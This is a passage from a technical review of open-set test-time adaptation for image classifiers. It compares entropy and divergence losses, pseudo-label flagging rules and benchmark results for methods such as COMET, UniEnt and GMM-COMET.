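*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) contains the same derivation.

The divergence is easier, because it contains only logarithms of probabilities. Since $\partial \log p_j / \partial l_k = \mathbb{1}[j = k] - p_k$,

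$$\frac{\partial D(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial l_k} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j} \left( \mathbb{1}[j = k] - p_k \right) = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

For an input flagged unknown, training raises $H$ or lowers $D$. Either way, the top logit goes down and the logits of very unlikely classes go up. For an input flagged known, the changes to the logits are the same size but in the opposite direction.

### A confident mistake, worked through

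Return to the zebra and the four-class model, and suppose that the zebra has an unknown flag. The model gives "horse" a probability of 0.97 and each other class 0.01. Its entropy is

$$H = -0.97 \log 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \log 0.01 \approx 0.168$$

The entropy gradient on the "horse" logit is then $-0.97 \times (-0.030 + 0.168) \approx -0.13$, and the divergence gradient is $0.97 - 0.25 = 0.72$. If the model is more confident, with 0.9997 for "horse" and 0.0001 for each other class, the gradients' magnitudes are about 0.003 and 0.75. The table also includes two less confident predictions, again with the remaining probability spread evenly.

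| Top probability | Normalised entropy | Size of entropy gradient on top logit | Size of divergence gradient on top logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 0.9997 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.75 |

The entropy and divergence losses have gradients of about the same size on unsure predictions, but on the most confident prediction the divergence's gradient is about 270 times as large. COMET normalises the entropy by dividing it by $\log 4$, which shrinks its gradients by a factor of 1.4 and widens the gap slightly.

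When the leftover probability is spread evenly, the size of the entropy gradient on the top logit simplifies to

$$p \, (1 - p) \, \Delta$$

where $p$ is the top probability and $\Delta$ is the gap between the top logit and the others. As the model grows more confident, $\Delta$ rises slowly while $1 - p$ shrinks exponentially, so the product goes to zero. With four classes it peaks at about 0.41, when the top probability is about 0.74.

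The softmax function causes this. Once "horse" has nearly all the probability, lowering its logit a little barely changes any of the probabilities or the entropy. The divergence changes more because it depends on the logarithms of the small probabilities, which change by about as much as the logit does.

If training could move the four logits freely, in tiny steps along the gradient, bringing the top probability down from 0.9997 to 0.97 would take about 65 times as long with entropy as with the divergence. Real training moves shared weights, so other inputs can speed this up or slow it down. UniEnt uses Adam, which rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. This can make up for gradients that are small across the whole batch, but Adam can't correct the imbalance within a batch, where unknown inputs with confident predictions still contribute far less than those with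 uncertain ones.

Both gradients are zero at the uniform distribution and nearly identical close to it. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) shows that 32-bit arithmetic can round the small entropy gradient near the uniform distribution to zero. This is harmless for flattening, because the prediction is already almost uniform.

### When a confident input can get an unknown flag

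The worked example matters only if a confident prediction can be flagged as unknown, which should be rare in COMET. COMET flags an input as unknown if the teacher's normalised entropy is at least 0.75. With four classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, this requires a top probability of about 0.65 or less. At 0.65, the two gradients are 0.39 and 0.40. The adapting model starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and the teacher is then updated to follow it, so the two usually agree on which inputs are unclear. The choice of loss hardly matters for those inputs. The problem with the zebra predicted to be a "horse" at 97% is instead that COMET flags it as known, because the prediction has low entropy.

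UniEnt and the two mixture-based methods flag inputs based on their features, so they can flag the zebra as unknown even if the softmax output is confident. With entropy as the loss, the gradient would then be small, and the correct flag would do little to change the prediction.

Schlachter and colleagues replaced the divergence loss in their mixture-based method with COMET's entropy loss and tested it on VisDA-C with some classes missing and some new. Performance fell significantly. They concluded that the divergence loss is better both at making predictions on known classes confident and at handling unknown inputs, but they did not look at gradients.

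Vanishing gradients could explain the result, but so could a difference in scale. The divergence loss sums over the inputs in a batch, while COMET's loss averages over them and divides by $\log K$. With a batch of 64 and the nine known classes of this test, the same raw entropy gradient is about 140 times smaller in COMET's version. The description of the experiment includes no change of weight to make up for this, and a fair test would need to match the scales first.

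The same group's results on each loss alone are equally hard to interpret. In the mixture-based method, the divergence loss alone did better than the contrastive loss alone, whereas in COMET the contrastive loss alone did better than the entropy loss alone. Schlachter and colleagues suggest that the divergence loss did better because it trains both the feature extractor and the classifier. COMET's entropy loss also trains both, so the difference more likely comes from the weighting, the dataset or the divergence itself.

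GMM-COMET returned to the entropy loss in 2026 but kept the mixture-based flags, the pairing that did worse in the 2024 experiment. Its ablations test the mean teacher and the drift losses but do not compare the entropy loss with the divergence.

### What earlier work says about the gradients

The comparison in the table follows from the formulas. Neither the Stuttgart group's papers nor *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* makes this comparison, but parts of it appear elsewhere.

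*Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) points out that entropy gradients vanish for confident predictions. It puts the largest gradient for two classes at probabilities of about (0.82, 0.18), which agrees with the formula above. But it deals with sharpening, where the vanishing gradient causes a different problem. Late in adaptation, most predictions are already confident, so they contribute almost nothing to further learning. To fix this, the paper uses a likelihood-ratio loss, whose gradient on the top logit is −1 at any confidence.

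*Deep Interpretable Classification and Weakly-Supervised Segmentation of Histology Images via Max-Min Uncertainty* (2020) is closer to the flattening case because it trains a classifier to make maximally uncertain predictions on the background regions of tissue images. The paper tries both entropy and a cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which has the same gradients as the divergence. It notes that the two share a minimum but "exhibit different gradient dynamics".

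In *Entropic Open-set Active Learning*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2023) train one yes-or-no classifier per known class and use human annotators to identify unknown images. On those images they apply a cross-entropy to the distribution (½, ½). They prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising each classifier's entropy, in the sense that both have the same optimum. The proof does not establish how fast a confident classifier reaches that optimum.

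The closest match, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), comes from research on language models. It aims to spread a model's probability evenly over all correct answers to a question, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate it on a few. It derives the gradients of both divergences and chooses $D(u \,\|\, p)$, because under entropy maximisation the likely answers dominate the gradient and the unlikely ones contribute little. It describes this difference as critical for escaping a concentrated distribution. The zebra that a classifier keeps confidently labelling "horse" is the same mathematical situation, though in a very different model.

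### The cost of a strong push

The divergence's gradient does not fade as predictions become confident, which helps correct a confident mistake but causes a problem on inputs flagged known. The loss on those inputs is $-D(u \,\|\, p)$, which has no lower bound. With four classes, each further unit on the top logit lowers the loss by about 0.75, however confident the prediction already is. Entropy has a minimum of zero and its gradient fades near that minimum, so a model that is already sure of "dog" receives almost no further gradient. With the divergence, the gradient persists for as long as the input is flagged known, and one way the model can respond is by growing its features.

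The divergence can be large even when no single class dominates. As a prediction approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), its divergence from uniform goes to infinity, although the top two classes still have about equal probability. The normalised entropy of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) is 0.5, exactly COMET's threshold for rejection.

Schlachter and colleagues note that if the data contain very few unknown inputs, little opposes their sharpening term, and the model could end up confidently predicting the same class for everything. They report that this never happened in their experiments. As a precaution for such data, they suggest using the usual classification loss, $-\log p_c$, for inputs flagged as known class $c$, and keeping the uniform target for unknown ones. Apart from a constant, this would be the Entropic Open-Set loss with guessed labels. Its gradient on the logits of a known input is $p_k - \mathbb{1}[k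 = c]$, which shrinks as the model becomes confident in the flagged class, and its gradient on an unknown input remains $p_k - 1/K$. It would also use the class name in the flag, which both the entropy loss and the divergence loss ignore.

From the gradients alone, this combination looks better than using either quantity for both jobs. It limits the gradient where the model is already confident and right, and still strongly corrects confident mistakes. But it relies on the flag to identify those mistakes. Suppose the model correctly classifies a dog with confidence 0.9997, but the dog is wrongly flagged as unknown. The entropy loss would barely change the prediction, with a gradient of 0.003, while the divergence would flatten it with a gradient of 0.75. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that the benefit of likelihood-ratio losses at high confidence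 depends on how reliable the confidence signal is. Entropy's weak gradient preserves confident predictions whether they are right or wrong, so the case for replacing it depends on how often the flags are correct.

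## How samples are flagged, and what wrong flags do

Some flagging rules use the entropy of the model's own prediction, and others compare an input's features with those of the known classes. Both make mistakes, but they differ in whether adaptation can make those mistakes worse.

### Two entropy thresholds

Feng, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Open-Set Hypothesis Transfer with Semantic Consistency*, plotted the entropy of a source model's predictions on new photographs and found different distributions for known and unknown classes. They therefore labeled inputs below a low entropy threshold with the model's top class, flagged inputs above a high threshold as unknown, and left out those in between.

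Their thresholds are 0.05 and 0.5 in normalised entropy. COMET uses the same rule with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows what these thresholds mean for a four-class model when the probability not given to the top class is spread evenly over the other three.

| Top probability | Normalised entropy | Flag with 0.05 and 0.5 | Flag with 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.03 | top class | top class |
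| 0.97 | 0.12 | none | top class |
| 0.85 | 0.42 | none | none |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | unknown | none |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | unknown | unknown |

Feng and colleagues use a stricter threshold than COMET for flagging a sample as known and a looser one for flagging it as unknown. Their rule leaves the zebra with a 97% "horse" prediction unflagged, while COMET's flags it as a horse. Both rules wrongly flag the sketched dog in the last row as unknown.

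Schlachter and Yang varied COMET's thresholds only when adapting from photographs to sketches, and the exact values made little difference. The H-score stayed between 46.1% and 46.4% as they moved the thresholds from 0.15 and 0.85 to 0.35 and 0.65. Feng and colleagues found that the measure of confidence also mattered little. When they replaced entropy with the top probability, average accuracy per class on the VisDA data fell only from 70.8% to 69.6%.

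*Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) presents AEO, a method for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. Zhao, Li and colleagues write in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) that AEO separates known from unknown inputs with one fixed entropy threshold. A single threshold leaves no middle band to discard, so the method treats even the least certain inputs as either known or unknown.

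### The mean teacher

Feng and colleagues take all their flags from the source model, which never changes. COMET takes them from the mean teacher, which starts as a copy of the source model. After each batch, gradient descent updates the weights $\theta_t$ of the adapting model, known as the student, and the teacher's weights $\tilde\theta_t$ move a small step towards them:

$$\tilde\theta_t = \alpha\,\tilde\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

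With COMET's setting of $\alpha = 0.999$, the teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way toward the student's at each update. An unusual batch can disrupt the student but hardly affects the teacher, so the teacher's flags are steadier. Final predictions come from the student because it adapts faster.

The teacher's weights change slowly, so the teacher stays close to the source model for a long time. One pass through the 55,388 photographs in VisDA-C takes 433 batches of 128. After that many updates, the source weights still make up $0.999^{433}$, or about 65%, of the teacher's weights.

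Schlachter and Yang also varied $\alpha$ from 0.99 to 0.9999, and the H-score again barely changed, from 46.4% to 46.2%. At 0.9999, the source weights would keep more than half of their initial share in the teacher for 887,000 images, more than DomainNet contains. In this test, a nearly frozen teacher therefore worked about as well as one that followed the student.

The teacher helped more when the domain kept changing. In GMM-COMET, Schlachter and Yang found that removing the teacher caused a significant drop in performance on CIFAR-100-C, where the type of image damage changes often. On DomainNet, which has fewer and longer domains, removing it made little difference when some classes were missing and some were new. With only known classes present, removing it improved the results. They suggest that the teacher's averaging slows adaptation where the model doesn't need the extra stability.

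### How a confident mistake reinforces itself

COMET flags the zebra with the 97% prediction as "horse" and sharpens that prediction, which makes the model more confident in the mistake. In the online setting each image arrives only once, so sharpening one affects later predictions only on other, similar images. A zebra with a 90% "horse" prediction has a normalised entropy of about 0.31 and gets no flag. But if sharpening the first zebra raises the prediction for similar images to 93%, their entropy falls below 0.25 and later zebras also get "horse" flags. Known inputs can be wrongly flagged in a similar way. Flattening the predictions on a few sketched dogs can push the entropy of other sketches past 0.75, so COMET flags those as unknown too.

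A mean teacher delays this feedback but doesn't remove it. Averaging cancels errors that vary from batch to batch, but if the student classifies every zebra as a horse, the average contains the same error.

Taking flags from a frozen model stops the feedback, because nothing the student learns can change them. But this also means the flags cannot improve as the student adapts to sketches. If the source model gives a zebra a 99.5% "horse" probability, Feng and colleagues' rule flags it as "horse" no matter how long adaptation runs.

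### A Gaussian mixture over features

The mixture-based method of Schlachter and colleagues flags inputs by their position in feature space. A linear layer, trained along with the model, first compresses each feature vector to a 64-dimensional vector $r_i$. The method describes each known class by a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance, and updates both with every batch.

True labels are unavailable, so the model's softmax probabilities determine how much each input counts towards each class. For class $c$ and batch $t$, the total weight and the mean are

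$$s_t(c) = \alpha\, s_{t-1}(c) + \sum_i p_c(x_i), \qquad \mu_t(c) = \frac{\alpha\, s_{t-1}(c)\,\mu_{t-1}(c) + \sum_i p_c(x_i)\, r_i}{s_t(c)}$$

and the covariance follows the same pattern. Here $\alpha = 0.999$ makes old batches fade slowly, so the mixture accumulates information that a single batch of 64 could not supply.

The method calculates the likelihood of each input's features under every class's Gaussian, then scores the input by the normalised entropy of these likelihoods. It flags low-scoring inputs as their most likely class and high-scoring inputs as unknown, and leaves those with scores in between unflagged.

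The two thresholds come from the first 30 batches. In each batch, the method finds the scores that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the inputs. It averages these values over the batches and then keeps them fixed. This avoids choosing thresholds by hand, but it assumes that the data contain unknown classes. In the first batch of 64, the 16 inputs with the highest scores are flagged as unknown even if there are no unknown classes, in which case all 16 flags are wrong.

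With the mixture, a confident prediction no longer leads directly to a known flag. Suppose the zebra with the 97% "horse" prediction lies midway between the horse and dog clusters in the compressed space. Its likelihoods under the two classes are then similar, so it can get an unknown flag despite its confident prediction.

The softmax output still affects the mixture, because the zebra counts as 0.97 of an image in the estimate of what horses look like. One zebra among many horses changes that estimate very little. If zebras are as common as horses and the model is equally confident about both, the centre of the "horse" cluster moves to halfway between them. Zebras then look like typical horses, and the mixture repeats the softmax's confident mistake.

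The entropy of the likelihoods can also miss an unknown sample that is far from every known class but much closer to one than to the others. For example, suppose there is a single feature, with horses centred at 0 and dogs at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A zebra at 5 is equally likely under both classes, so it gets the maximum entropy. A zebra at −5 is five standard deviations from the horses, but its "horse" likelihood is still $e^{100}$ times its "dog" likelihood, so the entropy is almost zero and the zebra is flagged as a horse.

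The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class centre relative to that class's spread, would catch this zebra. GMM-COMET uses it on CIFAR-10-C and keeps the likelihood entropy for DomainNet and CIFAR-100-C. Schlachter and Yang found that the distance works better with few, well-separated classes. But Schlachter and colleagues had found it clearly worse than the likelihood entropy on VisDA-C with nine known classes, so having few classes does not by itself make the distance the better choice.

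The VisDA-C comparison also included the entropy of the softmax output, which gave significantly lower H-scores than the likelihood entropy. This favours flags based on features, but the method uses the same score to reject inputs in its final predictions, so the gain could come from better flags, better rejection or both.

In one VisDA-C run, the share of inputs given a flag stayed near 50% for the first 30 batches and then climbed to about 85%. Schlachter and colleagues take this as a sign that adaptation works, because fewer inputs remain uncertain. But confident mistakes would also raise the share, and the accuracy of the flags is not reported for this run. They acknowledge that if the early flags are too inaccurate, the clusters may never form and adaptation could fail completely, although this didn't happen in their experiments. As a precaution, they recommend discarding more inputs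 at the start.

GMM-COMET fits the mixture to the teacher's features and uses the teacher's softmax outputs as weights, which slows the feedback further. It sets its thresholds over the first 50 batches. On the CIFAR data, these batches contain 3,200 images that all have the same type of damage, but GMM-COMET then applies the thresholds to all 15 types in the sequence.

### UniEnt's filter and soft weights

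Gao and colleagues compute UniEnt's flags entirely from the source model's features. Each known class has a prototype $w_c$, for which they use the class's weight vector in the source model's last layer. The score is the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, between the input's features $F_0(x)$ and the closest prototype:

$$S(x) = \max_c \frac{F_0(x) \cdot w_c}{\lVert F_0(x) \rVert \, \lVert w_c \rVert}$$

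UniEnt rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. In the paper's tests, the scores formed two peaks, with known inputs mostly in the peak at higher scores. UniEnt therefore fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores and calculates the probability $\pi$ that each input belongs to that peak. It flags inputs with $\pi$ of at least 0.5 as known and the rest as unknown.

The filter ignores the length of the feature vector, so it can catch some confident mistakes. Suppose that all four prototypes have length 1 and the last layer has no bias terms. A zebra has a feature vector of length 20, with a cosine of 0.5 to "horse" and 0.2 to the other classes. Its logits are 10, 4, 4 and 4, which gives "horse" a probability of 0.993. If real horses typically have a cosine of 0.9 to "horse", the filter can still flag the zebra as unknown because its cosine is only 0.5. Neither the softmax probability nor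 the filter would reveal a zebra whose features point almost exactly in the "horse" direction.

Because the source model is frozen, UniEnt's flags avoid the feedback that affects COMET's. But their quality depends on the source model's features, so they don't improve as the student does. The filter also always fits two peaks, even to a batch that contains only known classes. Gao and colleagues varied the ratio of unknown to known inputs from 0.2 to 1 but did not test a ratio of zero.

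The soft weights of UniEnt+ reduce the harm from doubtful flags but not from confidently wrong ones. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, a zebra with $\pi = 0.55$ gets a net sharpening weight of only 0.1, but a zebra with $\pi = 0.95$ gets 0.9.

### How often the flags are right

Feng and colleagues measured the accuracy of their flags on two datasets. On Office-31, which contains photographs of office objects, the flags were 96% accurate for known classes and 90% accurate for unknown ones. On VisDA, where the source model had learned from computer renderings, the figures were 77% and 61%. These accuracies cover only flagged inputs, and they are higher because inputs with intermediate scores were left unflagged.

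Zhao and colleagues tested rules that label every input as known or unknown, on images with noise, blur and similar damage. They used entropy and the energy score, which depends on the overall level of the logits as well as on their differences. The K-means rules split the scores into two groups, each around its own centre. For the "best threshold" rows, they tried every threshold and kept the most accurate. This requires the true labels, so these rows give an upper limit on the accuracy a threshold can reach. The table shows the percentage of inputs that each rule labelled correctly.

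| Rule | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 74.7 | 70.7 | 59.2 | 55.4 |
| K-means on entropy | 70.2 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| K-means on energy | 73.9 | 65.9 | 56.8 | 55.0 |
| Entropy, best threshold | 76.0 | 70.2 | 59.9 | 67.1 |
| Energy, best threshold | 75.4 | 68.8 | 60.5 | 65.4 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the mixture is within about a percentage point of the best entropy threshold. A better way of choosing the threshold would help little, because the scores of known and unknown inputs overlap. On ImageNet-C, the gap is almost 12 points, so the choice of threshold also matters. Even the best threshold gets a third of the flags wrong.

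At the mixture's accuracy, a batch of 200 images would have about 51 wrong flags on CIFAR-10-C and 89 on ImageNet-C. If known and unknown images are equally common, guessing would produce 100.

The mixture row may not describe UniEnt's filter. Zhao and colleagues write that UniEnt fits its mixture to energy scores, but Gao and colleagues fit it to cosine similarities and use energy only to evaluate the adapted model. The table also leaves out rules that discard uncertain inputs, such as COMET's. These rules should be more accurate on the inputs they keep.

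### What a wrong flag does to the loss

The loss reinforces wrong flags, so the model finds it harder to reject a zebra (an unknown class) that was flagged as known, or to accept a dog (a known class) that was flagged as unknown. Zhao and colleagues found that visibly damaged images of known classes are often flagged as unknown, so the loss flattens predictions on the images that the model needs to adapt to.

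An ablation by Gao and colleagues fits this account. They compared UniEnt with a version that sharpens predictions on inputs flagged as known but does not flatten predictions on the rest. Adding the flattening term improved detection of unknown inputs in all six comparisons but lowered accuracy on known classes each time, by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. Wrong flags could explain the drop, but flattening predictions on correctly flagged inputs can also flatten those on known classes, because the model uses the same weights for both.

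The entropy loss can nevertheless tolerate many wrong flags if they are scattered. Take a group of images so similar that the network gives them all the same prediction, with normalised entropy $I$. If a share $c$ of them has known flags and the rest have unknown flags, COMET's entropy loss for the group is proportional to

$$c\,I - (1-c)\,I = (2c - 1)\,I$$

The loss is lowest at zero entropy if $c$ is above one half, and at maximum entropy if it is below. The majority of the flags therefore determines whether training sharpens or flattens the group's predictions, and the minority only slows the change. With 70% known flags, training still sharpens the predictions, but at 40% of the full strength. Mistaking one known class for another has no effect because the entropy loss does not depend on which known class is assigned.

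For data with very few unknown inputs, Schlachter and colleagues suggested an alternative, a cross-entropy loss with a uniform target for unknown inputs. With this loss, the best prediction for a group with mixed flags is instead the average of the targets. With four classes, 70% "dog" flags and 30% unknown flags, that average is (0.775, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075). Its normalised entropy is 0.56, so a model with a rejection threshold of 0.5 would reject every dog in the group.

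The majority rule is less helpful when errors cluster. If most dog sketches are flagged as unknown because they look unusual, the entropy loss pushes predictions for the whole group towards uniform, even if the flags on other images are accurate.

### A simulation with controlled errors

Schlachter, Fuss and Yang (2025), in *Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation*, tested the effect of wrong flags. They used the true labels of VisDA-C to create flags with a chosen accuracy for a chosen share of the images. A flag with the wrong class name, such as "horse" for a dog, counted as an error.

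They first ran the source model on the images and calculated how far each normalised entropy was from the nearer end of the scale:

$$d_i = \min(I_i,\, 1 - I_i)$$

They flagged the 40% of images with the smallest $d_i$. They gave the true label to the 90% of these images with the smallest $d_i$ and a wrong label to the rest, so that 90% of the flags were correct.

The wrong labels imitate the errors of real flagging rules. An unknown image gets the known class with the highest probability under the source model. A known image gets the most likely wrong class if that class's probability is at least the normalised entropy, and is flagged as unknown otherwise. For the sketched dog with probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the most likely wrong class has a probability of 0.2 and the normalised entropy is 0.96, so the dog is wrongly flagged as unknown. Schlachter and colleagues chose this rule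 because most errors of both the mean teacher and the mixture are known images flagged as unknown.

They compared COMET's full loss with the cross-entropy loss just described. In every experiment, the renderings and photographs shared six classes. The partial-set test added six classes found only in the renderings, the open-set test added six found only in the photographs, and the open-partial-set test added three of each kind. The table shows results with flags on all images, as percentages averaged over three runs. The partial-set figures are accuracies, and the others are H-scores.

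| Label accuracy | Partial-set, COMET loss | Partial-set, cross-entropy | Open-set, COMET loss | Open-set, cross-entropy | Open-partial-set, COMET loss | Open-partial-set, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.6 | 91.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 71.1 | 82.5 |
| 90% | 33.1 | 82.0 | 71.8 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 76.5 |
| 80% | 29.0 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 50.3 | 65.0 | 63.7 |
| 70% | 23.4 | 35.1 | 64.1 | 33.4 | 58.6 | 46.4 |
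| 50% | 19.0 | 6.5 | 56.3 | 10.1 | 48.0 | 21.5 |
| 30% | 17.9 | 0.5 | 45.5 | 2.5 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 3.1 | 28.3 | 1.4 |
| No adaptation | 17.1 | 17.1 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 26.9 | 26.9 |

The top row gives the upper bounds. The best existing online method, the Gaussian mixture, reached 41.2%, 59.9% and 60.3% in the three tests, so better flags could bring large gains. With perfect flags, cross-entropy beats the COMET loss in every test, and by more than 16 percentage points in the partial-set test.

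Cross-entropy needs more accurate flags than the COMET loss does. Schlachter and colleagues found that it needs an accuracy of about 70%, and that below this it does worse than the unadapted model in at least one test. Even at 70%, it improves on the open-set baseline only if at least 70% of the images have flags. The COMET loss still helps at an accuracy of about 30% if at least 40% of the images have flags, although the partial-set gain is then often less than two points. Feng and colleagues measured accuracies of 77% and 61% on VisDA, one above the cross-entropy minimum and one below it, but they used a different network and class split.

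With inaccurate flags, the model trained with cross-entropy classified almost everything as unknown. The averaging effect described above explains part of this, because false unknown flags flatten the average target. But when Schlachter and colleagues stopped giving unknown flags to known images, the results improved only slightly. They suspect that contradictory targets leave many of the model's predictions uncertain. They think the COMET loss avoids this because its contrastive part compares images with each other without prescribing outputs.

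With flags on all images, however, cross-entropy does better than the COMET loss in the partial-set test whenever at least 70% of the flags are correct. When flag accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, cross-entropy loses 9.9 points, about what it would lose if it failed only on the tenth of images with wrong flags. The score with the COMET loss falls from 75.6% to 33.1%, so the wrong flags must also harm predictions on many correctly flagged images.

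Schlachter and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of the partial-set test to false unknown flags, since every rejection is an error when all classes are known. When they prevented these flags in a check at 50% accuracy, the COMET loss rose from 19.0% to 41.4%.

The placement of the errors probably makes this worse. At 90% accuracy, the wrong flags all go to the tenth of images whose normalised entropy is closest to 0.5, which is also the rejection threshold, and most flags on those images are wrong. The entropy term then flattens the predictions for the known images that were closest to being accepted, and the contrastive term pushes those images away from every class average.

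The simulation can't separate these two effects because it always uses the terms together and gives the entropy term a weight of only 0.01. Its results apply to the COMET loss as a whole and are little evidence of how well the entropy term alone would work when flags are wrong.

The number of flags matters in different ways depending on the category shift. The next table shows the COMET loss at selected accuracies.

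| Share of images with flags | Partial-set, 90% accurate | Partial-set, 100% accurate | Open-set, 70% accurate | Open-set, 100% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7 | 63.7 | 46.9 | 54.7 |
| 20% | 54.2 | 71.8 | 57.1 | 63.7 |
| 50% | 38.5 | 74.4 | 60.4 | 70.0 |
| 100% | 33.1 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 75.2 |

Schlachter and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the flags matters more than their number, which supports discarding the middle band. The partial-set results strongly agree, since at 90% accuracy, flags on a tenth of the images work much better than flags on all of them. In the open-set test, however, flagging everything at 70% accuracy gives 64.1%, compared with 54.7% for perfect flags on the most confident tenth. Discarding most inputs can therefore do more harm than good, and the form of category shift is usually unknown in advance.

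Real confident mistakes are also likely to be more harmful than the simulated ones. The zebra with a 97% "horse" prediction has a $d_i$ of only 0.12, so the simulation correctly flags it as unknown unless the chosen accuracy is very low. COMET's rule would flag it "horse". At the same overall accuracy, the simulation mostly makes errors on uncertain images, while an entropy-based rule also makes errors on images the model is confident about.

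The simulated flags also stay fixed while the model adapts, so the study doesn't test how flags and predictions affect each other. Schlachter and colleagues note that real flags typically become more numerous and more accurate as the model adapts. In later work on GMM-COMET, Schlachter and Yang warn that a difficult domain can instead produce so many wrong flags that the model cannot recover, even when the next domain is easier.

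## Results when both the domain and the set of classes change

COMET, the mixture-based method and GMM-COMET all have to flag unknown inputs themselves. Most of the evidence on the entropy loss in this setting comes from the Stuttgart group's benchmarks of these methods, which used images that differ from the training data in both appearance and classes.

### COMET on DomainNet and VisDA-C

Schlachter and Yang tested COMET on three of DomainNet's styles (paintings, photographs and sketches), which gives six pairs of training and test domains. VisDA-C has one pair, with renderings for training and photographs for testing. The model was a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. It processed each batch of 128 images once and made its predictions before learning from the batch.

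The experiments created category shifts by withholding classes from training or testing. In DomainNet's partial-set test, the model was trained on 345 classes and tested on only 200 of them. In the open-set test, it was trained on 200 classes and tested on those plus 145 new ones. In the open-partial-set test, it was trained on 200 classes and tested on 150 of those plus 145 new ones. The VisDA-C tests used the same class splits as the simulation with controlled flags.

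The comparison includes the source model, which rejects inputs with the same entropy threshold as COMET, and two other adaptation methods, GLC and OWTTT. GLC assigns pseudo-labels by clustering and normally needs the whole dataset at once. OWTTT works online and compares each image's features with a growing pool of reference vectors. COMET has two versions. COMET-P uses the average features of each class in the original training data, while COMET-F estimates these averages from flagged test images. The table shows accuracies for the partial-set tests and H-scores for the others, in percent, with DomainNet averaged over its six pairs.

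| Method | DomainNet, partial-set | DomainNet, open-set | DomainNet, open-partial-set | VisDA-C, partial-set | VisDA-C, open-set | VisDA-C, open-partial-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 27.0 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 17.1 | 31.7 | 26.9 |
| GLC | 14.8 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 44.7 | 39.1 |
| OWTTT | 27.9 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 56.0 | 47.3 |
| COMET-P | 37.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 33.4 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
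| COMET-F | 35.8 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 52.7 | 45.7 |

Both versions of COMET beat the source model in every test, including each of the six DomainNet pairs, but the gains varied widely. In the open-set test, COMET-P gained only 0.7 points when the domain changed from paintings to photographs, where the source model scored 57.8%. It gained 8.3 points from sketches to paintings, where the source model scored 30.7%. OWTTT beat COMET-P on that second pair, 47.0% to 39.0%, and also led on VisDA-C whenever there were new classes.

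COMET's clearest advantage is in the partial-set tests, where COMET-P gained ten points on DomainNet and OWTTT gained less than one. Every input flagged as unknown in these tests actually belongs to a known class, so the flattening term is unlikely to have helped. The gain must come from the contrastive loss, the sharpening term or both.

GLC scored far below the source model on DomainNet. A batch of 128 images cannot contain an example of each of 200 or more classes, so GLC's clustering has too little data. COMET is less sensitive to batch size. In a test from photographs to sketches, COMET-P scored about the same with batches of 16 as with batches of 128 and only slightly lower with batches of 8, whereas OWTTT was already worse than the source model with batches of 32.

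The results report only H-scores, not the two accuracies behind them, so they don't show what kind of improvement COMET made. If one accuracy is 100%, the other needs to be only $H/(2-H)$ to give an H-score of $H$. COMET-P's 49.4% on DomainNet could therefore come from any known-class accuracy from 33% to 100%.

Better flags would probably help COMET more than a better loss. In the simulation by Schlachter and colleagues, the same loss with perfect flags beat COMET-F by more than 22 points in every VisDA-C test. When half of the images have flags and half of those flags are correct, the simulation scores 53.4% and 46.8%, close to COMET-F's two H-scores. But the same setting scores only 19.7% in the partial-set test, well below COMET-F, so the match is too loose to estimate COMET's flag accuracy.

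### How much the entropy loss contributes

COMET uses two losses, and Schlachter and Yang measured their effects separately in only one of their 21 combinations of domain pair and category shift, the open-partial-set test from photographs to sketches. The source model scored 38.6% on this test and the full COMET-P scored 46.4%. The contrastive loss alone produced most of the 7.8-point gain.

The contrastive loss moves the features but never updates the classifier, and the model still rejects inputs by the entropy of the classifier's output. Moving the features was therefore enough to improve combined performance on labelling and rejection, without training the classifier to be uncertain about unknown inputs. The entropy loss adds to this improvement.

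The ablation may also understate what the entropy loss can do. If the loss kept its usual weight of 0.1 when used alone, its updates were ten times smaller than they would have been at full weight. Retuning the weight would settle this, as would testing the sharpening and flattening terms separately, but the COMET paper includes neither test.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) combines the same two entropy terms with a contrastive loss that pulls known inputs towards class averages and pushes unknown ones away.

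### The mixture-based method and the divergence loss

Schlachter and colleagues developed the mixture-based method, which uses the divergence loss, partly to save memory. COMET's teacher, a full copy of the network, takes about 94 megabytes, while the mixture takes about 0.3 megabytes for the nine known classes in VisDA-C's open-partial-set test.

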